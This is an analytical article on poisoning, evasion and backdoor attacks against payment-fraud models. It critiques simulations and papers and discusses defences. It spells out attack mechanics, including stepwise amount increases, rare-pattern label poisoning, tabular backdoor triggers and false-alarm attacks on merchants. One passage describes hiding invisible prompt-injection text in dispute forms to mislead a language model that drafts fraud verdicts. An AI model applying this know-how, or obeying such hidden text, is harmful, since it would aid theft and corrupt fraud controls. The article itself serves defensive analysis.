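The sums show that the attack as a whole worked in the simulation, but not how much the poisoning contributed, because Paladini and colleagues had no comparison with a model that was never retrained. An attacker with a good surrogate would also have stolen money by evading such a model.

The growth in the amount stolen also does not show whether the poisoning worked. For attackers with limited knowledge, the weekly sum grew by between 21% and 128% on average, but their strategies already included raising the amounts by 75% to 175% in each round, within limits.

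Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference in losses between banks that retrained every week and those that retrained every two weeks. This suggests, though weakly, that the attacker's gains did not come mainly from poisoning the retrained models. If they had, weekly retraining should have led to noticeably larger losses. The clearest exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where losses were almost twice as high with weekly retraining.

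In Ventura's simulation, a conservative white-box attacker took about €8.7 million from domestic victims when the bank retrained its random forest weekly, and €2.1 million when it retrained every two weeks. Ventura attributes the difference to faster poisoning. However, the attacker also raised the amounts after every retraining, so the weekly schedule allowed about eight increases in eight weeks instead of four.

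Ventura's totals are unrealistic as forecasts of losses. The attack covered 15 customers, 11 of whom mostly sent money within Italy. In the most extreme white-box result, those 11 lost €45.5 million, or more than €4 million each, which is far more than an ordinary current account holds. The results are more useful for comparing the attacker's strategies. Against one tree-based model, a grey-box attacker who raised only the size of the transfers took €1.17 million from domestic customers without being flagged. One who raised only the number of transfers took €0.71 million, also without being flagged.

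Biarese's comparison of attack algorithms also suggests that evasion is the main cause of the theft. Except when they had full knowledge, attackers stole far less with methods that followed a surrogate's gradient than with methods that used only its decisions. Biarese attributes this to the less accurate surrogates used in the gradient methods. If the quality of the surrogate matters this much, a large part of the theft depends on getting each payment past the current model.

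To measure the poisoning, researchers could run the same attack against three models: one never retrained, one retrained with the attacker's payments labelled as fraud, and one retrained with them labelled as legitimate. The difference between the results for the last two would be the effect of the false labels. Without that test, the Milan results are good evidence that a patient attacker could repeatedly get fraudulent payments past these models, but only weak evidence that retraining on mislabelled payments made the models worse at catching the fraud. The three findings are not independent, because Michele Carminati co-wrote the article and supervised both theses. Ventura's thesis dates from 2021–22, before the article appeared, so the theses are not a later generation of work.

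### The missing customer

Paladini and colleagues assume that a victim is protected only if the model flags a fraud, on the grounds that bank staff usually review only flagged transactions. But customers also check their accounts and can report fraud themselves. The simulation leaves this out, so a victim in it could lose thousands of euros over two months without calling the bank.

In the working card-fraud system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the firm blocked a large majority of the affected cards within ten days of the first fraud. This includes blocks from every cause, so it does not show what customers contributed. Still, blocking cards this quickly leaves little time for a two-month attack on one card.

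A customer who complains after two weeks would prevent most of the loss, because the largest thefts come last. If the amount stolen grows by 21% a week, the lowest rate in the limited-knowledge results, the first two weeks account for about 13% of the eight-week total. If it doubles every week, they account for only about 1%. These rough estimates assume steady growth.

A complaint also allows the processor to correct the training data. If the example processor learns of a missed fraud after ten days and corrects the label, only one or two weekly models will have trained on the wrong label, instead of 12 or 13.

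The assumption is less unreasonable for online banking than for cards. Ventura's attacker may use malware that changes the web pages a victim sees, which could presumably hide a transfer for a while. A thief who has only a card number cannot alter the cardholder's statement or stop the bank's notifications.

Other advantages of the simulated attacker are also hard to carry over to cards. The attacker watches the victim's transfers before and during the attack, so it can imitate their usual times and amounts. A thief who buys a stolen card number typically knows the number and perhaps the owner's address, but not that the owner buys petrol on Fridays. Ventura's attacker can even change the apparent internet connection and the receiving account. The only field it can't change is the destination country, which made a large difference for customers who mostly sent money abroad. In 11 of 12 black-box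 tests, logistic regression caught the attack on every one of these customers, although there were only four.

Two kinds of card payment could still poison a model without prompting a complaint. One is a fraud too small for the cardholder to notice. The other is a payment that attackers make with their own card, perhaps at an accomplice's shop, to make a pattern look harmless before they use it with stolen cards. This second kind has no victim, and its "legitimate" label is correct. The Milan simulations did not test it, and it would avoid their weakest assumption.

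### How many payments does it take?

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning through payments is practical. They argue that a production system handles so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough to affect training. They do not test this argument with an experiment.

Poisoning the training set as a whole would be hard. One per cent of the example processor's 90-day window is 900,000 payments, or 10,000 a day, which is five times the number of frauds the processor sees each day from all criminals combined. Each attempt also needs a usable card.

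Later in the same paper, they concede that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight, which may make the attack easier. How much easier depends on the weighting. The Milan researchers made a transfer's weight decline exponentially with age, to about 37% of its initial value after half a year. Under that rule, the latest week at the example processor would carry 9.7% of the total weight, only slightly more than the 7.8% it would carry if every payment counted equally. If the weight fell to 37% after only 30 days, the latest week would carry about 22%, but an attacker would still need about 320,000 payments in that week to reach 1% of the total weight.

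However, a fraud model scores a payment partly by comparing it with the card's own history, which is much smaller than the whole window and is sometimes the better baseline. If a card made 90 payments in 90 days, five more make up 5.3% of the new total of 95.

One affected feature is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a payment exceeds the card's average. If the 90 payments have a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $20, a $200 payment has a z-score of (200 − 40) / 20 = 8.0. Adding five payments of $100 raises the mean to (90 × 40 + 5 × 100) / 95 = $43.16 and the standard deviation to about $23.63. The z-score of the same $200 payment then falls to (200 − 43.16) / 23.63, or about 6.6.

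This lowers the score noticeably, but 6.6 standard deviations is still extremely unusual. Twenty payments of $100 would lower it to 5.1, and no number of them would bring it below about 3.9, which explains why the simulated attackers raised the amounts in steps. A busy card's history offers some protection because each added payment changes a long record less than a short one. With a 30-day average and only 30 earlier payments, the same five additions would lower the z-score from 8.0 to 5.4.

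So far this is evasion, because the shift in the card's profile affects live scoring even if the bank never retrains. It becomes poisoning when the five payments enter the training set wrongly labeled as legitimate and the next model learns to treat similar purchases as legitimate. The experiments in Milan combined the two effects, because the bank also computed a customer's aggregated features from transfers it believed to be legitimate.

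A small number of examples can affect a model where it has few others to learn from, even though the five payments on one card are a negligible part of the 90 million rows in the training set. Suppose 400 payments in the window share a rare combination of merchant type, new device and high amount, and 200 of them are frauds. The fraud rate for that combination is 50%. If an attacker gets another 100 frauds stored as legitimate, the recorded rate falls to 200 in 500, or 40%. Those 100 payments are about one in a million of the training set. If the threshold corresponded to a 45% chance of fraud, adding them could let any thief's payments with that combination through.

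However, payments with that combination already score above the threshold, so the processor declines or reviews most of them, and the reviewed ones get correct labels. The attacker therefore has to start with payments that the current model already misses and move outwards from there. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an approved payment may still lead investigators to block the card later, so the attacker cannot tell from an approval whether the payment has kept its false label.

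Paladini and colleagues reported that an attacker with limited knowledge contributed between 0.011% and 0.024% of all transfers in the bank's data, or roughly 55 to 114 of 476,000. Since nobody separated the effects of poisoning from those of evasion, the result fits two explanations equally well. Either very few transfers are enough to poison the models, or these transfers barely changed them and the attacker succeeded by other means.

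The objection of Lunghi and colleagues therefore holds for attempts to change a large model's behaviour overall, but is weaker for attacks on rare patterns or individual cards. They ask how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat, and the Milan experiments do not provide that number for card payments.

### Training the model on invented frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence meant to stop the attacker's first payment. Before each retraining, the bank selects some recent legitimate transfers at random. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful attacker can imitate, and changes details that are harder to fake, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It then runs these invented frauds through a provisional model. If the model approves one, the bank replaces the original transfer in the training set with the invented one, labelled "fraud". It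 then trains the final model on the modified set.

The method is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples made to deceive it. It works with any type of model. The table gives the average sum stolen with the defence in place and the change from the undefended model.

| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with a second, unsupervised model | €49,000 (−6%) | €25,000 (−56%) | €207,000 (−24%) |
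| Random forest | €4,000 (−93%) | €14,000 (−83%) | €89,000 (−70%) |
| XGBoost | €1,000 (−99%) | €0 (−100%) | €102,000 (−76%) |
| Logistic regression | €63,000 (−75%) | €87,000 (−72%) | €295,000 (−56%) |
| Neural network | €114,000 (−57%) | €97,000 (−65%) | €326,000 (−35%) |
| Support vector machine | €25,000 (−91%) | €36,000 (−86%) | €247,000 (−73%) |

XGBoost gained the most from the defence. With it in place, attackers with limited knowledge stole nothing in four of six combinations of knowledge and strategy. However, the first row of the detailed results shows that a conservative black-box attacker stole 31.89% more with the defence than without it (€61,491 rather than €46,622). The article's introduction reports this increase as the smallest reduction.

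The drawback was that false positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. At the example processor's higher threshold, that would mean roughly 670 to 4,130 more wrongly suspected payments every day. Paladini and colleagues chose their settings so that false positives would at most double, a limit that a bank might well find too lenient. The customers affected would presumably be those whose honest behaviour resembles the invented frauds, such as someone paying a new recipient from a new phone.

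Whether the defence is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how common the attack is, because the bank would bear that loss every day, even when nobody was trying to poison the model. Lunghi and colleagues warn more generally that if the risk is low, excessive robustness means a continuing loss of accuracy, with more false alarms or more ordinary frauds missed.

Paladini and colleagues also found that the defence caught many of the first attempts but was less effective once an attacker had got a transfer through. Against the support vector machine, a greedy grey-box attacker stole 68% less in total, but the amount stolen from the remaining victims grew by 256% a week instead of 83%. They suggest that the model had by then adapted to the attacker's behaviour. A small first theft would also produce a high growth rate, so this is not clear evidence of poisoning either.

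Two existing defences did not help consistently. Anomaly detection looks for training examples that stand out, but these transfers did not because they imitated the victim. Standard adversarial training, developed for images, was tested only on the neural network. It cut the average loss by 4% in the grey-box case and increased it by 13% in the black-box case. A bank that relied on a technique because it had worked well elsewhere could easily overestimate its protection.

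The successful defence would need to be adapted for cards. A card payment has no receiving account, and a purchase in a shop has no internet connection, so the invented frauds would have to differ in other ways, perhaps in the merchant or the location. The method also assumes that the bank's initial training set contains none of the attacker's payments. Experts could ensure this for the several hundred thousand Italian transfers by checking them by hand, but 90 million records would be too many to check this way.

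Some cheaper precautions address the poisoning itself. The example processor could wait ten days before using an unflagged payment as an example of honest behaviour, while adding confirmed frauds immediately. Going by Nguyen and colleagues' figures, the firm would have blocked most of the affected cards by then and could correct the labels. However, the model would also learn about new honest habits ten days later. In the Milan simulations, missed frauds went into the next training set without this delay.

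When a cardholder reports a fraud, the firm should also recalculate the card's aggregated features. Otherwise it corrects the label but leaves the five $100 payments in the card's average, which still makes the next large purchase look less unusual. Paladini and colleagues excluded known frauds when computing customer profiles. Using a median instead of an average would also help, because five large payments among 95 barely change the median.

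### Poisoning that causes false alarms

Unlike a thief, who wants the model to approve more payments, some attackers might want it to decline more. Such an availability attack could target the processor's whole system or, more plausibly, a single merchant.

The attack could work through ordinary payments that are all correctly labelled. For example, an online shop might receive 9,000 payments in 90 days, of which 18 (0.2%) are fraudulent. A rival then makes 300 small purchases there with stolen card numbers, without trying to disguise the fraud. The cardholders complain, and the processor correctly records 300 more frauds. The shop's fraud rate is now 318 in 9,300, or 3.4%, 17 times the earlier rate. If the model uses the merchant's recent fraud rate as a feature, or learns at the next retraining to associate this merchant with fraud, the shop's honest customers will get higher fraud scores.

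Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because they are all correct. This distinguishes it from an attack in which somebody disputes honest payments to get them labelled as fraud. The processor's totals would not reveal it either. If the shop has about 100 honest customers a day and its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the model stops four or five more of them each day. The merchant would notice, but the processor already has 6,490 alarms a day, and its total would rise by less than 0.1%. Almeida's monitor would also miss the attack, because it raises an alarm when declines fall, and here they rise.

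The attacker needs fewer payments here than in an attack on the whole model, since 300 are enough to dominate the record of a small merchant. The attacker has to use up 300 stolen card numbers and gets no money back directly, so the attack makes sense only for someone who profits from the shop's trouble. The Milan researchers simulated thieves and measured the money they stole, so their results don't show how well false-alarm poisoning would work. A processor can prepare for this attack by tracking declines for each merchant separately and having someone review a sudden burst of fraud at one shop before training the next model on those payments.

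## Tampering with stored training data

A fraudster who can only make payments needs a card for every attempt, has to get each payment past the current model and cannot change anything already in the database. Someone with write access to the training data has none of these limits. They can edit a payment from two months ago, give a card an impossible 30-day average or give a payment any label. With a single database command, they could alter 900,000 payments, or 1% of the example processor's training window.

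Insiders such as data engineers have write access as part of their job. An intruder can get it by stealing an employee's login or breaking into the data lake, the store where a firm keeps raw copies of its records. A supplier of training data needs no access, because the firm loads the supplier's records itself.

Suppliers can have far more influence than their share of the records suggests. Suppose the example processor has too few frauds, at 180,000, and buys 200,000 synthetic ones, which a program has generated to resemble real fraud. They would make up only 0.2% of the training set but more than half of its frauds. A synthetic record doesn't correspond to a real payment, so the processor cannot check it against a bank statement. If the records come from another bank instead, only that bank can check them.

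### Edited, invented and missing records

Editing stored values can teach a model to rely on a misleading feature. If an intruder gives every stored fraud the same unusual merchant code, the model learns to treat that code as a sign of fraud and gives other features less weight. If the firm then tests the model on payments held back from the same database, recall looks excellent because those frauds carry the code too. Live frauds don't carry it, so the model misses many of them, and the firm may not find out until the labels arrive. A subtler edit, such as making some frauds look slightly more ordinary, would lower recall a little and could pass for a normal change in fraudsters' habits.

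An intruder can make a fraudulent pattern look harmless by inserting records. In the earlier example, 200 of the 400 payments with a rare combination were frauds. Adding 400 invented payments with the same combination, labelled legitimate, would cut the recorded fraud rate from 50% to 25%, and none of them would have to get past the model. Even testing on a validation set without the invented records would barely reveal the damage, since 200 frauds are about 0.1% of the total. Copies of real records can have the same effect, and near-copies are harder to find than exact ones.

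Deleting the 200 frauds would have a stronger effect, because the combination would then look entirely safe. If the intruder deletes them before the firm sets aside its validation data, the firm never tests the model on them and recall doesn't fall. The only trace is a total of 179,800 frauds instead of 180,000, which the firm would notice only by comparing it with a separate record, such as its list of chargebacks.

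Shuffling the rows of a finished table makes little difference to a model built from decision trees, but changing payment dates can harm it. A fraud with a false date may drop out of the 90-day window, which has the same effect as deleting it. Wrong dates also corrupt any aggregated features the firm recalculates from stored payments. A model that reads a card's purchases as a sequence is more vulnerable to reordering because the order is part of its input. These effects of deletion and reordering follow from how training works, but none of the experiments described below measured them.

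### A backdoor in a small table

A model can learn a backdoor, which works only when its trigger is present, from invented records added to its training data. Suppose a table holds 10,000 payments. In 100 of them, the customer used a new device and spent more than $500, and 90 of those 100 are frauds. An attacker adds 50 invented payments that also combine a new device with a large amount, and labels them legitimate. The trigger is a purchase in an aquarium shop at exactly 3:33 a.m., which all 50 have in common.

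The fraud rate for large payments on new devices is now 90 in 150, or 60%. But a decision tree can also split these payments by shop and time. The 50 payments at the aquarium shop include no frauds and the other 100 include 90, so the tree learns an exception for the aquarium shop and otherwise scores payments as before. Honest customers are unlikely to produce the trigger by chance, so a validation set without it gives the same recall and number of false positives as before the attack.

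Without the odd shop and time, the tree could not have separated the invented payments from similar ones, and the scores of all similar payments would have dropped. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images of handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly reduced ordinary accuracy, whereas a random forest with a backdoor misclassified every digit that carried the trigger but stayed close to its normal accuracy on the rest. These results may not hold for payments, so experiments on tabular data matter more here.

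### Experiments on tables and purchase histories

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues tested attacks on several neural networks and on XGBoost, the tree-based method also used in the Milan experiments. Their data were loan records and scientific data on forests, particle physics and astronomy. The attacker could alter training records but did not know which model would be trained on them.

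In one version of the attack, the trigger was a value 10% beyond a feature's normal range. The models learned this easily, and 37 altered records in the forest data were enough to plant the backdoor in one network, but a simple range check would catch the trigger. A better-hidden version set three important features to their most common values, so that only the combination was unusual. In most tests, it succeeded almost every time with up to 3% of the records altered. Accuracy on records without the trigger hardly changed in most experiments, although on the loan data it was only 66–67% before the attack.

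The attack did not always need false labels. Pleiter and colleagues also added the out-of-range trigger only to records that already had the label the attacker wanted, so a bank that checked every label would find no errors. On the loan data, this worked about as well as the version with false labels but required altering about twice the share of records.

Some of the high success rates are weak evidence of a backdoor. In the particle-physics data, the common-value trigger made even an unpoisoned model give the attacker's answer in most cases.

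The same problem affects the most relevant experiment, which used 284,807 real card payments. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) calculated a single trigger that shifts many features at once and stays close to common values. They added it to 1% to 10% of the training records, chosen at random, and gave all of these records the label they wanted the model to produce. They calculated the trigger using a neural network, then tested whether it also worked on XGBoost. The table shows the XGBoost results with 1% of records altered. The census data cover people's incomes, and the marketing data show whether bank customers opened a deposit.

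| Data | Answer the attacker wants | Share of records with that answer anyway | Attack success | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Legitimate | 99.8% | 99.87% | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Card payments | Fraud | 0.2% | 99.93% | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Census | Low income | 76% | 99.11% | 85.18% | 85.09% |
| Census | High income | 24% | 98.50% | 85.18% | 85.41% |
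| Bank marketing | No deposit | 53% | 93.55% | 85.27% | 84.68% |
| Bank marketing | Deposit | 47% | 95.21% | 85.27% | 84.86% |

The first row is very weak evidence that a thief could hide almost any fraud. Tajalli and colleagues define success as the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, which does not exclude payments that were legitimate anyway. Because only 0.17% of these payments are frauds, an unpoisoned model that caught three-quarters of the frauds and raised no false alarms would also classify 99.87% of all payments as legitimate. A useful test would apply the trigger only to frauds and count how many the model then missed.

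The second row is convincing, but it shows a backdoor that causes false alarms, which is an availability attack. A count of the labels would also reveal it, because labelling an extra 1% of payments as fraud raises the recorded fraud rate about sevenfold. Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models automatically, gave no warning when the researchers tried the attack there with 2% of records altered. The resulting model classified all the card payments with the trigger as fraud, and its normal accuracy did not fall.

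The census and marketing results are better evidence that a backdoor can work in boosted trees, because both classes are common in those data. They do not show that a criminal could use one in card fraud, because the method keeps each feature within its observed range but does not check whether a real purchase could produce the combination. An attacker who can edit stored records must still later make a payment that contains the trigger, and a cardholder cannot directly set most aggregated features. The two studies also share three researchers, so they are not fully independent.

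A trigger made of purchases would be easier to use. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on bank customers' purchase histories, written as sequences of merchant codes. They added one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed the labels on those histories. Many of the poisoned networks kept roughly their normal accuracy but gave the wrong answer when the codes appeared, although some attempts failed. A trigger made of common codes needed four or five purchases. On one dataset, this trigger worked against one type of network only if the purchases came last, so a thief would have had to make them just before the theft.

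The networks were tested on predicting whether customers would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to and whether they were married, but not on detecting fraud. Even without poisoning, they were right only 55–64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best-hidden attacks also required control over the model or its training, not just the ability to tamper with records.

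On the customer-departure data in this study, a poisoned network gave the same answer as a clean one for only 62% of customers, even on histories without the trigger. Comparing the old and new models' answers payment by payment could therefore reveal a change that does not show up in overall accuracy. The firm would first need to know how much two clean models normally disagree, which may be a lot when both are this inaccurate.

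Tampering with stored records can affect newer models without any retraining. A tabular foundation model has already learned from many other tables, and it makes a prediction by reading example records along with the new case. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker planted three records among the examples. On a table named "creditcard", when the attack changed the model's answer, the planted records carried about 81% of the weight in its decision. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes planting a backdoor through the example records. A processor that used such a model would have to protect its example records as closely as its live systems, because a change to them could affect the next payment.

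### Access, signatures and records of origin

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to limit who can change training data and to sign each dataset digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Whoever makes a later change should sign the new version, and a log that nobody can overwrite should record where the data came from and what happened to them. If the signature check fails before a training run, the firm should stop the training and audit the database.

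These measures work well against an intruder who has no valid key. They are weaker against an insider who is allowed to make changes, although the signature shows whose key was used. A signature also cannot show that a record was true when someone signed it. If a supplier plants a backdoor and then signs the file, the file will pass the check because it has not changed since the supplier signed it.

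Tampering is also harder to detect in payment data because labels change for legitimate reasons. The example processor may relabel up to 2,000 payments a day as customers report fraud, and a malicious change could go unnoticed among the corrections. It would help to sign the amount, time and other fixed details when the payment arrives, and to keep labels in a separate log. Two successive weekly training sets share about 83 million payments, and the fixed details of those payments should be identical in both. Any difference needs an explanation, as does any payment that has appeared or disappeared. This comparison would catch most later edits, insertions and deletions, provided the intruder could not also change the older copy.

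The firm also needs to keep the exact data used to train each model. The NSA and its partners describe attackers who edit Wikipedia just before it publishes its regular snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the false text before anyone corrects it. An intruder who knew when the example processor retrained could change its records beforehand and restore them afterwards. The live database would then look normal, but the saved training data would still contain the changes.

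For bought data, the agencies suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a certificate cannot rule out tampering that the supplier has missed. The firm can also mark every record with its source and train one model with the supplier's records and one without. If the two models score the firm's own payments very differently, the firm should investigate. A backdoor might not show up in this test, because the firm's own payments may never contain the trigger. If the firm later discovers a problem with the supplier, it can use the source marks to remove all of that supplier's records and retrain.

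### Filters, holdout sets and statistical tests

The agencies also recommend filtering out unusual records before training. In fraud detection, this can remove genuine frauds, which are often unusual and which the model needs. Filtering may also miss poisoned records. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common filters on the census data, with 520 poisoned records among about 26,000. Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, none of them poisoned, whereas a random selection of 520 would have included about ten. The other filter, DBSCAN, found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged more than half of the clean ones.

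Other methods look for traces of the poison inside the trained model. Spectral Signatures examines a neural network's internal values for each training record to find a group that stands apart. Pleiter and colleagues found it the most effective of three defences they tested, but it mostly failed when they changed the trigger to values typical of the class they wanted the model to predict. It also failed in more than three-quarters of cases against the CatBack trigger, even though the researchers supplied the share of records they had poisoned.

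Fine-Pruning removes neurons from a neural network and retrains the rest on clean data. On the card payments, it cut the false-alarm backdoor's success rate to 0.15% in one network but left it at 91% in another. A processor that uses boosted trees could not apply this method directly, because trees have no neurons to remove.

A trusted holdout set is a collection of carefully checked payments that the people and programs handling the training data cannot change. It can reveal broad damage, such as the false merchant code that made recall look excellent, but it is less useful against narrow attacks. If the example processor's holdout contained 1,000 frauds, it would include on average about one of the 200 frauds with the rare combination. The holdout could reveal a backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger. It also becomes outdated as fraud changes, so the firm has to keep adding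 newly checked payments.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for a data source that was once known to be clean. The test checks whether later data still look as if they came from the same source. The paper proves that the test can detect an effective attack with a probability better than guessing, however much computing power the attacker has. That guarantee is weak for a bank, although the test did better in experiments on images, including traffic signs. Payments change with the seasons and as fraudsters switch methods, so the test might well raise false alarms on payment data.

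The NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes probably reflect natural drift, while sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. This distinction is unreliable for payments, because a holiday sale changes spending overnight and an intruder can spread edits over several weeks. The agencies also advise adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned records, and combining several models in case the poison affects only some of them. The 37 records in the forest data suggest that outnumbering a backdoor could be difficult. Combining models is little help if they all learn from the same altered records, since a trigger calculated on a neural network also worked on XGBoost.

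Routine retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Tajalli and colleagues changed a quarter of the features in part of the training data to imitate drift, then retrained two neural networks. On the census data, the backdoor's success rate fell to 19% in one network but remained at 99% in the other. Altered payments eventually drop out of the training window, but bought records may stay until somebody removes them. After discovering tampering, the firm would do better to restore the last version of the data it trusts and retrain on that than to wait for the altered records to expire.

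## Compromise of the fraud labels

Digital signatures can protect a payment's amount and time, but its label has to stay open to correction for weeks. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraud model's training set is generally not available online. This keeps outsiders from altering most fields, but any cardholder can change a label by disputing a payment.

### Six routes to a false label

| Route | Usual error | As ordinary noise | As an attack |
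|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder's dispute | Honest payment recorded as fraud | The customer doesn't recognise a purchase | The customer wants the money back, or a rival wants a shop's customers blocked |
| Unreported fraud | Fraud recorded as legitimate | The customer doesn't read the statement | The thief keeps amounts too small to notice |
| Investigator's verdict | Either | Haste or poor training | A bribe, or a thief who answers the bank's call as the cardholder |
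| Account in the case-management or labelling tool | Either | An employee opens the wrong case | An intruder uses a stolen login |
| Automatic labelling rule | Either, in bulk | The rule is wrong or out of date | Somebody alters the rule |
| Language model that assists review | Either, repeated across similar cases | The model misreads the case | Somebody hides instructions in text it reads |

The training set stores only the result, "fraud" or "legitimate", so the two right-hand columns look the same there. To tell them apart, the firm needs information from outside the training set, such as who entered the label, when and on what evidence.

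Dishonest disputes are the best-documented way that fraud labels are compromised. The industry calls them first-party fraud because the cardholder commits the fraud. Third-party fraud is committed by a stranger with a stolen card. Mattei and van Wezel (2025) asked 18 financial institutions to break down their chargebacks for *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, a report from the research firm Datos Insights. First-party fraud made up 14%, third-party fraud 57% and disputes unrelated to fraud about 30%. If a firm turned every fraud-related chargeback into a fraud label, about one in five of those labels (14 in 71) would be attached to a legitimate payment.

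That figure needs some care because a bank can leave disputes it recognises as false out of the training labels. The harmful disputes are the ones it doesn't recognise and so can't count. Other estimates are much higher. Merchants told Mattei and van Wezel that first-party fraud accounted for 21% of their chargebacks. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) gives 43.8%, from a survey of more than 250 merchants by a company that sells chargeback management. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since "friendly fraud" often includes honest mistakes. First-party misuse is probably increasing, as 64% of the more than 1,200 online merchants in a 2026 Visa survey said they had seen a rise.

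Cardholders may dispute legitimate payments by mistake as often as they do so dishonestly. In the consumer survey that Mattei and van Wezel report, about 10% of respondents in Britain and the United States, and 16% in Singapore, admitted disputing a purchase because they couldn't or didn't want to pay. Another 8% to 15% said they had been mistaken. Mastercard's figure for mistakes is far higher: 48% of consumers had disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate. Mastercard also describes "household fraud", in which someone who lives with the cardholder makes a purchase without telling them, and the right label for that payment isn't obvious.

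A customer who falsely disputes a purchase wants a refund and probably never thinks about the model. The dispute is theft from the merchant, but it only adds noise to the fraud labels unless somebody organises disputes to affect later scores. These false labels also make honest purchases look risky, which does not help a card thief who needs fraud to look safe.

Unreported fraud favours the thief because it mislabels fraud as legitimate, and these errors aren't spread evenly. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) calls this "hidden fraud" and describes it as one-sided noise that depends on the individual case and on related cases. The paper covers fraud by companies, but the description also fits card fraud. A cardholder is more likely to overlook a $9 charge at a familiar supermarket than a $900 charge at a foreign jeweller, so labels are least reliable for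 the frauds that look most ordinary.

An automatic labelling rule can mislabel many payments at once. Suppose a firm labels every payment on a card as fraudulent from the first fraud until the card is blocked. In the working system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the four payments after the first fraud all came within the same day on about 66% of the affected cards. The cardholder may have made some of these payments, and the rule would wrongly label them as fraud. An intruder who edits such a rule can corrupt many labels without changing each one individually.

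A language model that drafts or recommends verdicts creates a similar risk. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), one approach to generating labels automatically was right only 74.9% of the time. The task was to spot invented statements in chatbot answers, so a language model might do better or worse at fraud review. An attacker could also manipulate the verdicts by hiding text in a dispute form or a merchant's written evidence. Zeng and colleagues describe prompt injection with characters that human readers cannot see, which can lead a model to take actions its operator did not intend. If the verdicts become labels, the hidden text could affect fraud scores after the next retraining.

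### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Flipping 5% of the example processor's 180,000 fraud labels takes 9,000 changes, which is 0.01% of its training records. Flipping 5% of the legitimate labels takes about 4.5 million changes, 500 times as many. The phrase "5% of labels flipped" in a paper could refer to either.

The second kind would far outnumber the real frauds. If 5% of the labels in each class were flipped, the data would contain about 4.66 million recorded frauds, of which 171,000, or 3.7%, would be real. General research on label errors often treats 5% as a normal rate. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) says that well-established benchmark datasets typically contain at least 5% label errors. A payment firm could not use data in which 5% of legitimate transactions were labelled as fraud.

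The rarity of fraud also gives each fraud label more weight, because firms often balance the two classes for training by counting each fraud more heavily or generating artificial ones. If the example processor balanced the classes fully, the false fraud label from one dishonest dispute would count as much as the labels of about 500 undisputed purchases.

Even so, 9,000 flips spread at random over the frauds would have little effect. If a share *f* of all frauds has the wrong label, a payment type with a true fraud probability *p* shows a recorded rate of (1 − *f*) × *p*. With *f* at 5%, a true rate of 50% becomes 47.5% and a true rate of 10% becomes 9.5%. Every rate shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking of payments by risk stays the same. If the model flags payments with at least a 45% chance of fraud, the flips would cause it to miss only the types with a true rate between 45% and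 about 47.4%.

Random flips in both directions also preserve the order of payments by fraud rate, as long as fewer than half the labels in each class change. If 5% of each class is flipped, a true fraud rate of *p* is recorded as 0.05 + 0.9*p*, so the rate for an ordinary payment rises from 0.2% to about 5.2%. A model with unlimited data could still rank payments correctly, but one with limited data has to find the real frauds among many more false ones.

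An attacker needs far fewer flips if they are targeted. In the earlier example of a rare combination, 200 of 400 payments are frauds. Changing 21 of the fraud labels leaves 179 of the 400 payments labelled as fraud, or 44.75%, which is below the threshold. An attacker who could make 9,000 changes could do this to more than 400 such combinations. The 21 changes affect about one in 4.3 million training records, too few to detect by counting labels.

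### Label-flipping experiments

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is the insurance study that Zeng and colleagues use as an example of label poisoning in fraud detection. It compares random forests trained on 1 million insurance claims with and without 5% of the labels flipped. Recall fell from 88% to 47% with the flipped labels, as Zeng and colleagues correctly report. Precision, the share of alarms that are real frauds, fell from 79% to 38%, and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%.

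These results are inconsistent. An accuracy of 74.5% means 255,000 errors per million claims. Kure and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.8%, so at most 28,000 of these errors can be false alarms, and the rest must be missed frauds. With a recall of 47%, that many missed frauds would require about 45% of all claims to be fraudulent. The reported precision requires about 3.5%, and no test set can satisfy both. The figures for the clean model are also inconsistent, implying fraud shares of about 20% and 2%.

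The paper also says in one passage that the researchers flipped 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of fraud labels only. If they flipped only fraud labels at random, a fall in recall of 41 percentage points would be very hard to explain. Their workflow diagram puts the poisoning before the split into training and test data, so some test labels may have been false too. In that case, with 3.5% fraud and 5% of both classes flipped, even a perfect model would have a measured recall of only about 41%. False test labels would not account for the low precision, though, so they are at best part of the explanation.

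According to the abstract, defences restored 15% to 20% of accuracy on average, but the results section covers only the attack. The fall from 88% to 47% should not be used to estimate how label flipping affects a fraud model, even in insurance, until someone repeats the experiment.

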